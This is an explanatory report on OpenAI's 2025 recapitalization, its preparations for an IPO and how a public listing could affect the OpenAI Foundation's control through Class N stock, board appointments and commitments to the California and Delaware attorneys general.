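# A public listing of OpenAI and its effect on nonprofit control

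## How OpenAI is owned and what going public involves

OpenAI is the American company that makes the ChatGPT chatbot. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer system that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to pay for research and computing power. That subsidiary, much reorganized since, filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. If the sale goes ahead, the nonprofit will choose the company's board, and anyone with a brokerage account will be able to buy its shares.

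### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's current ownership structure dates from 28 October 2025, when it completed a recapitalization, a change in who owns a company and on what terms. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone*. He wrote that it followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, and that OpenAI made several changes as a result of those talks.

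The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation). The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group), a Delaware company that runs the business and would list its shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two have the same mission, and the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time.

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, an early investor, held roughly 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. At these valuations, the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation can appoint the whole board, but even at closing it was not the largest shareholder.

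The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a contractual right to obtain more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Until then, the Foundation's percentage can fall, because OpenAI Group has kept selling new shares to other investors since the closing.

A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests alongside a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case would be humanity.

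The PBC form gives directors considerable freedom to put the mission ahead of profit but does little to force them to. A PBC also needs no connection to a charity. Ordinary investors can own all of it and elect its whole board. OpenAI Group is unusual because the Foundation has power over its board, and looking separately at the rights that come with a share helps show where that power lies.

### What a share can carry

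A share is first of all a claim on money. Someone with 1% of a company's ordinary stock gets 1% of any dividend and, if the company is sold, 1% of what is left for stockholders. Since the recapitalization, all stockholders in OpenAI Group have held the same type of ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company.

Most shares also carry a vote. Stockholders vote on large matters such as mergers, and in an ordinary company they elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Many founders use dual-class stock to keep control of their companies after listing. Their shares might carry ten votes each and the public's shares one, so a founder can outvote everyone else while owning only a small part of the equity.

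A share can also carry a special right, such as the right to name directors, that no number of ordinary votes can override. The Foundation has this right through special shares called Class N stock. A founder with dual-class stock still has to outvote other shareholders to elect directors. The Foundation held only 26% of the equity at closing, but it could appoint every director without needing votes from Microsoft or the employees.

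Investors can also gain influence through contracts, independently of their shares. Fortune reported that Microsoft's deal preserved its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. That promise would hold whether Microsoft owned 27% of the stock or none.

### From confidential draft to first trade

An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which they normally trade on a stock exchange. A company selling shares in the United States must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, or qualify for an exemption, as private funding rounds do. For an IPO, the company typically files a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the shares on offer.

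The first S-1 can be a confidential draft. According to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025), companies once had to file the initial version and every amendment publicly. Fried Frank (2025), another law firm, writes that the SEC began accepting confidential drafts from "emerging growth companies" in 2012 and from every company planning an IPO in 2017. OpenAI needed the 2017 change because an emerging growth company can now have at most $1.235 billion in annual revenue, and OpenAI (2026) reported $2 billion a month in March. Its size also means that it must include three years of audited accounts in its prospectus, instead of the two required of emerging growth companies, and hold advisory shareholder votes on executive pay, from which those companies are exempt.

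SEC staff then read the draft and send comments, and the company revises it. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, staff look for disclosure that conflicts with the rules or leaves something important unclear. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the company and those who helped prepare the documents remain responsible for their accuracy. The staff's comment letters become public no sooner than 20 business days after the SEC clears the offering.

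The company must file its S-1 publicly before it starts selling shares. This filing is important to anyone interested in control because the prospectus must describe each class of stock and its rights, details the public cannot see while the draft is confidential.

In the roadshow that follows, executives and underwriters (the investment banks that manage and sell the offering) present the company to large investors, and the banks record in an "order book" how many shares each investor would take and at what price. Investors' valuations can change considerably during these weeks. Anthropic, the rival AI developer behind the Claude models, listed in November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that prospective buyers put its fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and $1.2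 to $1.3 trillion after technology stocks fell sharply on 5 November.

After collecting investors' orders, the company and its underwriters set the price. Once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the sale can go through. Anthropic filed its confidential draft a week before OpenAI did, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) dates the announcement of Anthropic's plans to October, so the quiet stage lasted about four months. Anthropic then moved quickly. It first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then enlarged the offering by about 19% and set the price at $83 on 18 November, with a syndicate of 22 banks, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

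Anthropic's shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic still received the offering price of $83 for each share it sold. The gain went to the investors who had bought at that price, and at that day's close it came to about $13.5 billion on the shares sold by the company itself.

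Most existing shareholders cannot sell on the first day of trading. Founders, employees and early investors usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period, typically 180 days. When it ends, many shares can reach the market at once, and the price may drop. Big offerings are volatile even without this effect. According to a study by the financial firm Truist, cited by Ya Libnan, more than half of the stocks in 32 of the largest IPOs ever fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

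From then on the company must file regular public reports, currently a quarterly report on Form 10-Q three times a year and an annual report on Form 10-K. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead, though National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) notes that the Nasdaq exchange has its own quarterly rule, which the proposal would not change. The proposal was still pending in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting. OpenAI could therefore list under one reporting schedule and soon afterwards be allowed to choose another.

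### Who gets the money, and what the company is worth

An IPO can combine two kinds of sale. When the company issues new shares, it receives the cash, and the total number of shares rises, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. When an existing shareholder sells shares, that shareholder receives the cash, and the total number of shares stays the same.

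In Anthropic's offering of 980 million shares, the company sold roughly 956 million and existing stockholders sold the rest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). WGCU reported that the company's seven founders sold more than 23 million. At $83 a share, Anthropic's sales come to about $79 billion before fees and the founders' to about $2 billion. Anthropic also arranged to sell another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

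Holders of private stock can sell before an IPO through a tender offer, in which a buyer, which may be the company or a group of investors, offers to purchase shares from many existing holders at a stated price for a limited time. Technology companies use tender offers to let staff sell stock while the company stays private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in June 2026 of a coming stock sale at $687.69 a share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. If outside investors buy the shares, the company raises no money and other shareholders' percentages stay the same. A listing removes most of the need for tender offers because employees can sell on the exchange after the lock-up.

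News reports usually give a single valuation for a funding round, which can mislead because there are two. The pre-money valuation is what the company and its investors agree it is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation adds that cash. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a funding round at $730 billion pre-money. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, and OpenAI gave the post-money valuation as $852 billion, the sum of $730 billion and $122 billion. The new investors' share of the company is their money divided by the post-money valuation, or 122 ÷ 852, which is about 14.3%. A reader who mistook $852 billion for the pre-money valuation would add the $122 billion again and get a share of 12.5%.

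The $122 billion was committed capital, and some of it came with conditions. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put OpenAI's latest target at up to $20 billion on a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which The Paypers describes as pre-money. If OpenAI raised the full $20 billion, the new investors would get about 1.6% whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money, because the raise is small relative to the valuation.

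Two accurate reports can give different percentages for the Foundation's stake, depending on which shares they count. On the day of its pricing, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes stock options and other promised shares. A holder with 20% on the first count has less than 15% on the second.

### Law, ownership and habit

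The Foundation's position depends partly on law and partly on the stock it owns. Delaware's statute requires directors to balance profit against the stated benefit, whether the company is listed or private. One kind of stock gives the Foundation a financial share, which shrinks whenever OpenAI Group issues new stock to others. The other gives it the right to appoint directors, which, as OpenAI describes it, is not tied to any percentage.

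Being private also gives OpenAI freedoms that are harder to pin down because they aren't written into a charter. A private company largely chooses its investors. It publishes its revenue when it likes, as OpenAI did in March in a post on its website. Its share price moves only when it raises money or arranges a sale, so a decision to hold back a product doesn't move the price that day. OpenAI's leaders seem to value this freedom. When the company filed in June, its statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*, acknowledged that some of what it wants to do is "likely easier as a private company". Altman told staff that if technology changes in surprising ways, there might be good reasons to be private while it happens.

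OpenAI has already given up a little of that privacy. In its March funding round, it raised more than $3 billion from individual investors through banks, and it said that several exchange-traded funds would hold its stock. A listing would go much further, and it would affect some sources of the Foundation's control more than others. The overall effect depends on how much of that control rests on law, how much on ownership, and how much on the habits of a private company.

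## OpenAI's preparations for a listing

OpenAI has confirmed only one formal step towards a listing, the draft S-1 it announced in June 2026. Its executives have since commented on timing several times, both publicly and to staff. Most reported figures, including the valuation OpenAI wants and its current target of the first half of 2027, come from journalists citing unnamed people.

### The June filing

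Before OpenAI filed for an IPO, Reuters reported in late October 2025, just as the recapitalization closed, that the company was preparing for an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Reuters cited unnamed sources and said OpenAI might file in the second half of 2026. By spring 2026, The Wall Street Journal expected a listing before the end of the year, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. When the March funding round closed, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company needed to be "public-company capable" but gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*.

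In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (8 June 2026), OpenAI wrote that it expected the news to leak, "so we're just announcing it". It had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while", because some of its plans, which it did not name, would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. It described the filing as a way to keep open the option of listing sooner. A draft S-1 does not oblige a company to list.

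The notice invoked Rule 135, an SEC rule that lets a company announce a planned offering without the announcement legally counting as an offer to sell. Such a notice may not name the underwriters, but Mint reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the two lead advisers on the listing of the rocket company SpaceX. Mint also said that companies usually list six to nine months after filing confidentially, which for OpenAI would mean December 2026 to March 2027.

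Altman played down the idea of a race with Anthropic. He told CNBC that "going public is a financing event" and that OpenAI was not focused on the timing.

### How the date moved to 2027

The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI might wait until 2027 and that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Bloomberg reported similar timing a day later, as Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. By these accounts, Altman had turned down an earlier listing at a lower price. CNBC added that OpenAI had not set a date or held the investor meetings that usually come before an IPO. OpenAI had not yet said anything about 2027.

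OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, told a meeting of all staff on 19 August that the company "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). This is the firmest commitment any executive has reportedly made, but she made it inside the company.

Altman ruled out 2026 on the record three weeks later, in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief on 11 September. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first such confirmation. "Given everything happening with safety," Altman said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said work remained on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. Asked to choose between 2026 and 2027, he said only "not 2026", which is much weaker than what Friar had told the staff.

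Unnamed people said in June that Altman was delaying the listing until he could get the price he wanted, while Altman said in September that the reason was safety. Both may be true. Price alone looks like a weaker explanation by the autumn, because OpenAI was asking private investors for a valuation well above $1 trillion and was still not listing. Altman gave the safety explanation on the record, but he would be unlikely to say publicly that he was waiting for a better price.

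At a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, on 4 November, an interviewer asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company would be ready for an IPO the following year. He said he thought so, according to UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027* (2026). *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) presented his answer as the company's expectation. But the question was about readiness, and a company can be ready to list for years without doing so.

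The narrower target, the first half of 2027, comes from a Financial Times report of about 1 December. According to a summary in the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), the newspaper spoke to six people familiar with OpenAI's fundraising. Altman had ruled out 2026 more than two months before Anthropic listed on 19 November, so Anthropic's listing can't be why OpenAI skipped that year, although another summary, by TechCentral.ie, presents the postponement as a result of it. Anthropic's reception may have affected how early in 2027 OpenAI wants to list.

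On 25 November, traders on Kalshi, a platform for betting on future events, put the chance of an official OpenAI IPO announcement by June 2027 at about 28%, down from more than 50% at the start of the month, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). They put the chance of an announcement by October 2027 at 50%. These odds predate the Financial Times report, and the traders have probably not seen OpenAI's plans, but the odds suggest that the target of the first half of 2027 could easily slip.

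### The autumn 2026 funding round

While it waited, OpenAI returned to private investors in September, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to the valuation, and on 22 October CNBC reported that OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, relayed CNBC's description of the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, and OpenAI wanted investors to sign by the end of the following week.

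OpenAI received about $11 billion on 6 November, and the total was meant to reach $20 billion within weeks, according to UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. T. Rowe Price, a large American fund manager, joined Coatue in this first payment. On 12 November CNBC put the total at $15 billion, half of what OpenAI had first sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Another $4 billion in payments or pledges during that week would explain the difference. By 1 December OpenAI had extended the deadline and was still trying to reach $20 billion.

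Reports also differ in how they describe the $1.25 trillion. Many simply call it "the valuation", including The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*, which carries Bloomberg's account and does not specify whether the figure includes the new money. CNBC published the figure first and, according to Dina, excluded the new money. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) also cites CNBC and calls the figure pre-money. The $1.25 trillion is therefore probably the pre-money valuation, and a full $20 billion would bring the post-money valuation to $1.27 trillion.

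This also explains the reported 47% rise since March, which compares the new $1.25 trillion valuation with the $852 billion at which the March round ended. The right way to measure a company's gain between two rounds is to compare its value just after the first with its value just before the second. If the number of shares had stayed the same in between, each share would be worth 47% more.

Even so, the round went badly by the standards of OpenAI's earlier rounds, which Exame notes had usually beaten their targets. According to TechCentral.ie, some advisers saw an unprecedented lack of interest from wealthy private clients, a group that had helped fill the March round. Some backers were annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Critics questioned its non-binding spending commitments and its use of annualized revenue, which projects a short period's sales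 over a year. OpenAI answered that annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

Some reasons for the change of mood had little to do with OpenAI. UNN links the change to worries about overspending on data centres and to new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. Investors had also begun to ask why OpenAI should be worth nearly as much as Anthropic despite its much larger losses.

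### Losses and forecasts

In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second, according to Interfax's *CNBC сообщил об инвестраунде OpenAI на $15 млрд*. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes the cost of paying staff in stock, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Including the $2.6 billion in stock pay, the loss was $13.5 billion, the figure in the Financial Times report. On these figures OpenAI had about $2.35 in operating costs for every dollar of revenue. The Financial Times put Anthropic's operating loss at $567 million.

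OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure looks within reach. In March, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, so the first quarter probably brought in about $6 billion. If revenue grew by half in the third quarter, to about $10 billion, the second quarter brought in a little under $7 billion. OpenAI would then need about $12 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast. To meet the 2027 forecast, it would need an average of about $26 billion a quarter, roughly twice the level it would have reached by the end of 2026.

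An operating loss differs from cash burn because it includes expenses such as stock pay, which uses no cash but reduces other shareholders' percentages, including the Foundation's. The best available figures for cash burn come from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

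### What pushes OpenAI towards a listing

The need for cash is the most obvious pressure on OpenAI to list, but despite its losses, the company could probably stay private through 2027 if its forecasts hold. Investors committed $87 billion in the March round, excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion. If the full $87 billion arrives, it would roughly cover the $85 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 combined, even without the autumn round or any cash it already had. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would need up to $35 billion more.

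OpenAI's longer-term funding needs are harder to meet from private investors alone. OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion in total on computing by 2030, Dina reports. Private investors have supplied very large sums before, but this autumn they hesitated over $20 billion, while Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November from its IPO and the private placement alongside it.

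Borrowing is the main alternative to selling shares, and it would not reduce the Foundation's percentage stake. OpenAI plans to borrow but has no credit rating from the major agencies, which can make loans more expensive. At the end of March it had an unused credit facility of about $4.7 billion, enough to cover little more than a month of its current cash burn. A listing would probably help OpenAI borrow, because lenders could read its audited accounts and see its market value. It isn't strictly necessary, though, since private companies can get credit ratings too.

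Amazon's conditional $35 billion gives OpenAI a more direct reason to list. Either a listing or reaching AGI would release the money, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) describes the $35 billion as "subject to future conditions" without naming them. Both reports date from the spring, and the two companies may have changed the terms since.

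If the terms still hold, they matter a great deal to the decision about when to list. OpenAI can choose when to list but not when it reaches AGI, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. The $35 billion is also more than the whole round that OpenAI has struggled to fill this autumn. The directors whom the Foundation appoints would be under pressure to list even before OpenAI has public shareholders, because each decision to stay private, even for a good safety reason, would delay that money.

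Employees and early investors also want to sell. In June, OpenAI planned a tender offer to meet some of the employees' demand, at the March valuation according to a person quoted in Mint. Such sales work as long as someone will buy at an acceptable price. A holder as big as SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has fewer ways to sell its stake. SoftBank expected to have about $65 billion in OpenAI by October, and its own shares fell by as much as 13% after the June reports of a delay, Dina writes. Its shareholders had been counting on an early listing.

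Friar has also argued that going public has value apart from the money. She called an IPO a potential "trust-building moment" for a company.

### What holds it back

Price is now a serious obstacle. Investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). Those who bought in November would then have a paper loss from the start. The Paypers had noted in October that a higher private valuation raises the level that public investors must support. The round that OpenAI meant as a bridge to an IPO has made the IPO harder to price. Anthropic's listing offers little encouragement, since its shares closed below their $83 offering price on 24 November, three trading days after their debut.

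OpenAI's losses also make a listing harder. Private investors have seen some of its accounts under confidentiality, but a public S-1 would show its audited costs to everyone, including customers and competitors. Readers could also compare its loss with Anthropic's much smaller one. OpenAI has a reason to wait, because a few more quarters of growth would help it argue that its spending is paying off, but each quarter costs about $10 billion at the current rate.

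Altman did not say which safety problem OpenAI would have to solve before it could list, or how anyone would know that it had. His concern was timely, since OpenAI had paused some training in August, and a few days before the interview Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of AI. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI was still citing its work on safety in October as the reason for the move to 2027. But without a stated condition, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is delaying for safety or waiting for a better share price. If it lists in early 2027, after technology stocks have recovered but with no visible change in safety, that would suggest it was waiting for a better price.

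Elon Musk's lawsuit is a smaller obstacle to a listing than it was. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken its founding commitment to remain a nonprofit. The claim was awkward for a company about to sell shares because it challenged the structure that buyers would be investing in. The three-week trial ended shortly before the June filing. Mint reports that an advisory jury found Musk had waited too long to sue, and that the judge immediately adopted its verdict. Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and complained that nobody had ruled on the merits.

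He is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI won because the court found that Musk had sued too late, and an appeals court that disagreed about the time limit could send the claim back for trial. But no court has ordered OpenAI to undo the recapitalization, and investors put at least $11 billion into the company after the verdict. The suit looks more like a risk for OpenAI to explain in its prospectus than an obstacle to listing.

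OpenAI may also have to settle who its other owners will be. Mint reported, without details of the terms, that OpenAI was talking to the Trump administration in June about the government taking a stake. The stake could range from a small block of ordinary shares to stock with special rights, and investors would want to know which before buying.

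## What the Foundation controls and whether a listing could change it

The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake in OpenAI Group and still control the board through its Class N stock, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Bracy campaigned for California to intervene in the restructuring and now wants the SEC to intervene too.

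Two sets of documents define the Foundation's rights. One is OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, also called its charter, which created the company and binds its directors and shareholders. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The one share above the round number would be consistent with a Class N of a single share, though Donovan does not break the total down by class.

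The other set records what OpenAI promised the two attorneys general so that they would not oppose the recapitalization. It consists of a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) and a "statement of no objection" from Delaware's attorney general.

### Appointing and removing directors

Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and "the power and authority", without the word "sole", to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has the same difference in wording.

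The difference matters because other shareholders can remove directors too. Under Article V of the certificate, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The statement was written by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the company's original plan.

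The Foundation alone appoints directors, and it can remove any of them at any time, but the other shareholders also have power to remove directors. Many summaries get the removal power wrong. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove directors, and JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* called its authority over both "exclusive". OpenAI's statement that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time" is accurate but omits the other shareholders' power.

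Public shareholders would find it very hard to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director, because the Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote. If every share has one vote and the threshold covers all shares, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes in October 2025, and they would need about 83% if the Foundation's stake fell to 20%. At closing, Microsoft and the Foundation together held more than half the shares, so nobody could have removed a director against the Foundation's wishes without Microsoft's help. This is probably still true, and it will remain true as long as the two together hold more than a third of the shares.

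Even a successful vote to remove a director would achieve little, because the Foundation would choose the replacement. OpenAI Group had nine directors in September 2026, so the other shareholders could remove only three in a year. Removing a majority would take longer, and by then the Foundation would have replaced the first three.

Not For Private Gain worries that shareholders could still pick off the directors they consider too devoted to the mission. A director who expected to lose a seat for holding back a profitable model might hesitate to do so. But the Foundation could appoint someone with the same views, so the threat bears more on individual directors than on the Foundation's control. That control is also wider than the equivalent at Anthropic, where a trust appoints only a majority of directors and the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to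 Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

### Decisions that need the Foundation's approval

The Foundation can also block certain decisions. As long as it holds Class N stock, the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires its written approval before OpenAI Group can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of the certificate that contains its mission;
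- agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the holder of Class N.

In the charters of venture-backed companies, a deemed liquidation event is usually a merger or sale that gives someone else control. OpenAI Group therefore can't merge into another company or sell its main business without the Foundation's consent, even if every other shareholder wants the deal. A funding round dilutes the Foundation's ownership, but the limits on new voting shares stop OpenAI Group from diluting the Foundation's control in the same way.

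The exception for Class B leaves it unclear what vote that stock carries on directors. OpenAI Group can authorize more Class B stock, and issue it to pay for acquisitions, without the Foundation's approval. Class B would not need an exception if it had no vote on directors. Perhaps the exception refers to the vote to remove directors, which would fit with the Foundation's sole power to appoint them. The public S-1 should explain whether the shares sold in the IPO are Class B and exactly what vote they carry.

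### Promises to the attorneys general

Four of the commitments bear most directly on a listing.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | When it ends | What an IPO triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation | The Foundation, by refusing to approve a change; the attorneys general | No end date, but the Foundation loses its veto if it gives up Class N | Nothing, unless OpenAI changes the mission |
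| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general, through the Foundation | No end date, but the Foundation's veto over changes depends on Class N | Nothing |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under a contract with OpenAI Group; the attorneys general | No end date in the memorandum; the contract is not public | Nothing in the memorandum; the contract's terms are unknown |
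| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice of major changes | The California attorney general | When both sides agree in writing to end the memorandum | Nothing, unless the IPO comes with one of those changes |

The memorandum with the California Attorney General has no expiry date, and a listing would not trigger any of its clauses. The superior court in San Francisco hears any dispute about it. Both sides can agree to end it, so a future attorney general could release the Foundation from its promises.

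The memorandum is between California's attorney general and the Foundation. OpenAI Group did not sign as a party in its own right, so if it broke one of the promises, California would probably have to sue the Foundation, which would then have to use its power over the board to correct the breach. Public shareholders are not parties either, so the memorandum gives them no obvious way to sue over a broken promise. Delaware's attorney general has a separate basis for acting. The Delaware Department of Justice describes her as the legal representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

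The rule on safety and security is the biggest departure from an ordinary PBC. On these questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule is in Article III of the certificate, so it binds them whether or not the shares trade on an exchange. It covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) complains. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

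The rule may apply to the timing of the IPO. The directors could weigh Amazon's conditional $35 billion against Altman's reason for ruling out 2026 if they treated the listing as an ordinary financing decision, but not if they treated that reason as a safety issue.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all of its meetings as an observer. The committee can require safety measures, including stopping a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused others by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back.

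The committee's power over OpenAI Group depends on a contract that neither side has published. The California Attorney General must receive a copy and any material amendments, and the Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. A separate agreement requires OpenAI Group to supply the Foundation with staff and technology, and under the memorandum nobody can end that agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The memorandum does not give the committee's contract the same protection. Ending the committee's contract would break the promise to California, but the contract could contain expiry terms, and investors' contracts with private companies often end at an IPO. Not For Private Gain therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights and the Foundation's Class N powers would survive a listing.

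The Foundation must give notice at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice doesn't count. California can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives it no veto. To stop a change, the attorney general would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

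### Overlapping boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI Group board, which they are supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain counted ten Foundation directors in September 2026, nine of them on both boards, and found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The Foundation had added two of these directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless" if directors who sit on both boards put the company first. OpenAI replies that shared boards "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. Later in September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He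 is only an observer at OpenAI Group, so OpenAI kept its promise to have a second director who serves only the Foundation. His appointment probably strengthens the committee more than the Foundation's board, where nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. Those nine must take yearly training on their separate duties, which may help an honest director notice a conflict of interest but cannot remove it.

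### Four ways a listing could test control

In the simplest case, OpenAI sells ordinary shares and does not amend the certificate. The Foundation would still appoint every director, and the mission, the safety rule and the committee's place within the Foundation would stay the same. The sale would not be a change of control, so it would not require 21 days' notice to California. If the shares could vote on the election of directors, the Foundation would have to approve their issue in writing, since the exception for Class B covers acquisitions but not a public offering. The Foundation's directors would presumably agree, as most of them would already have voted for the IPO as directors of OpenAI Group. The two-thirds vote would become slightly easier to reach because the Foundation would own a smaller percentage of the shares.

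However, companies usually rewrite their certificates when they list, partly because the private version is full of special terms for earlier investors. Underwriters might then ask for changes that would make the shares easier to sell, such as having Class N expire after ten years or letting public shareholders elect a few directors. Either change would need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California. Dropping the safety rule would also need the Foundation's approval, because the rule is in the same article as the mission. It would not clearly require the 21 days' notice, which covers changes to the mission itself, but it would break a separate promise in the memorandum.

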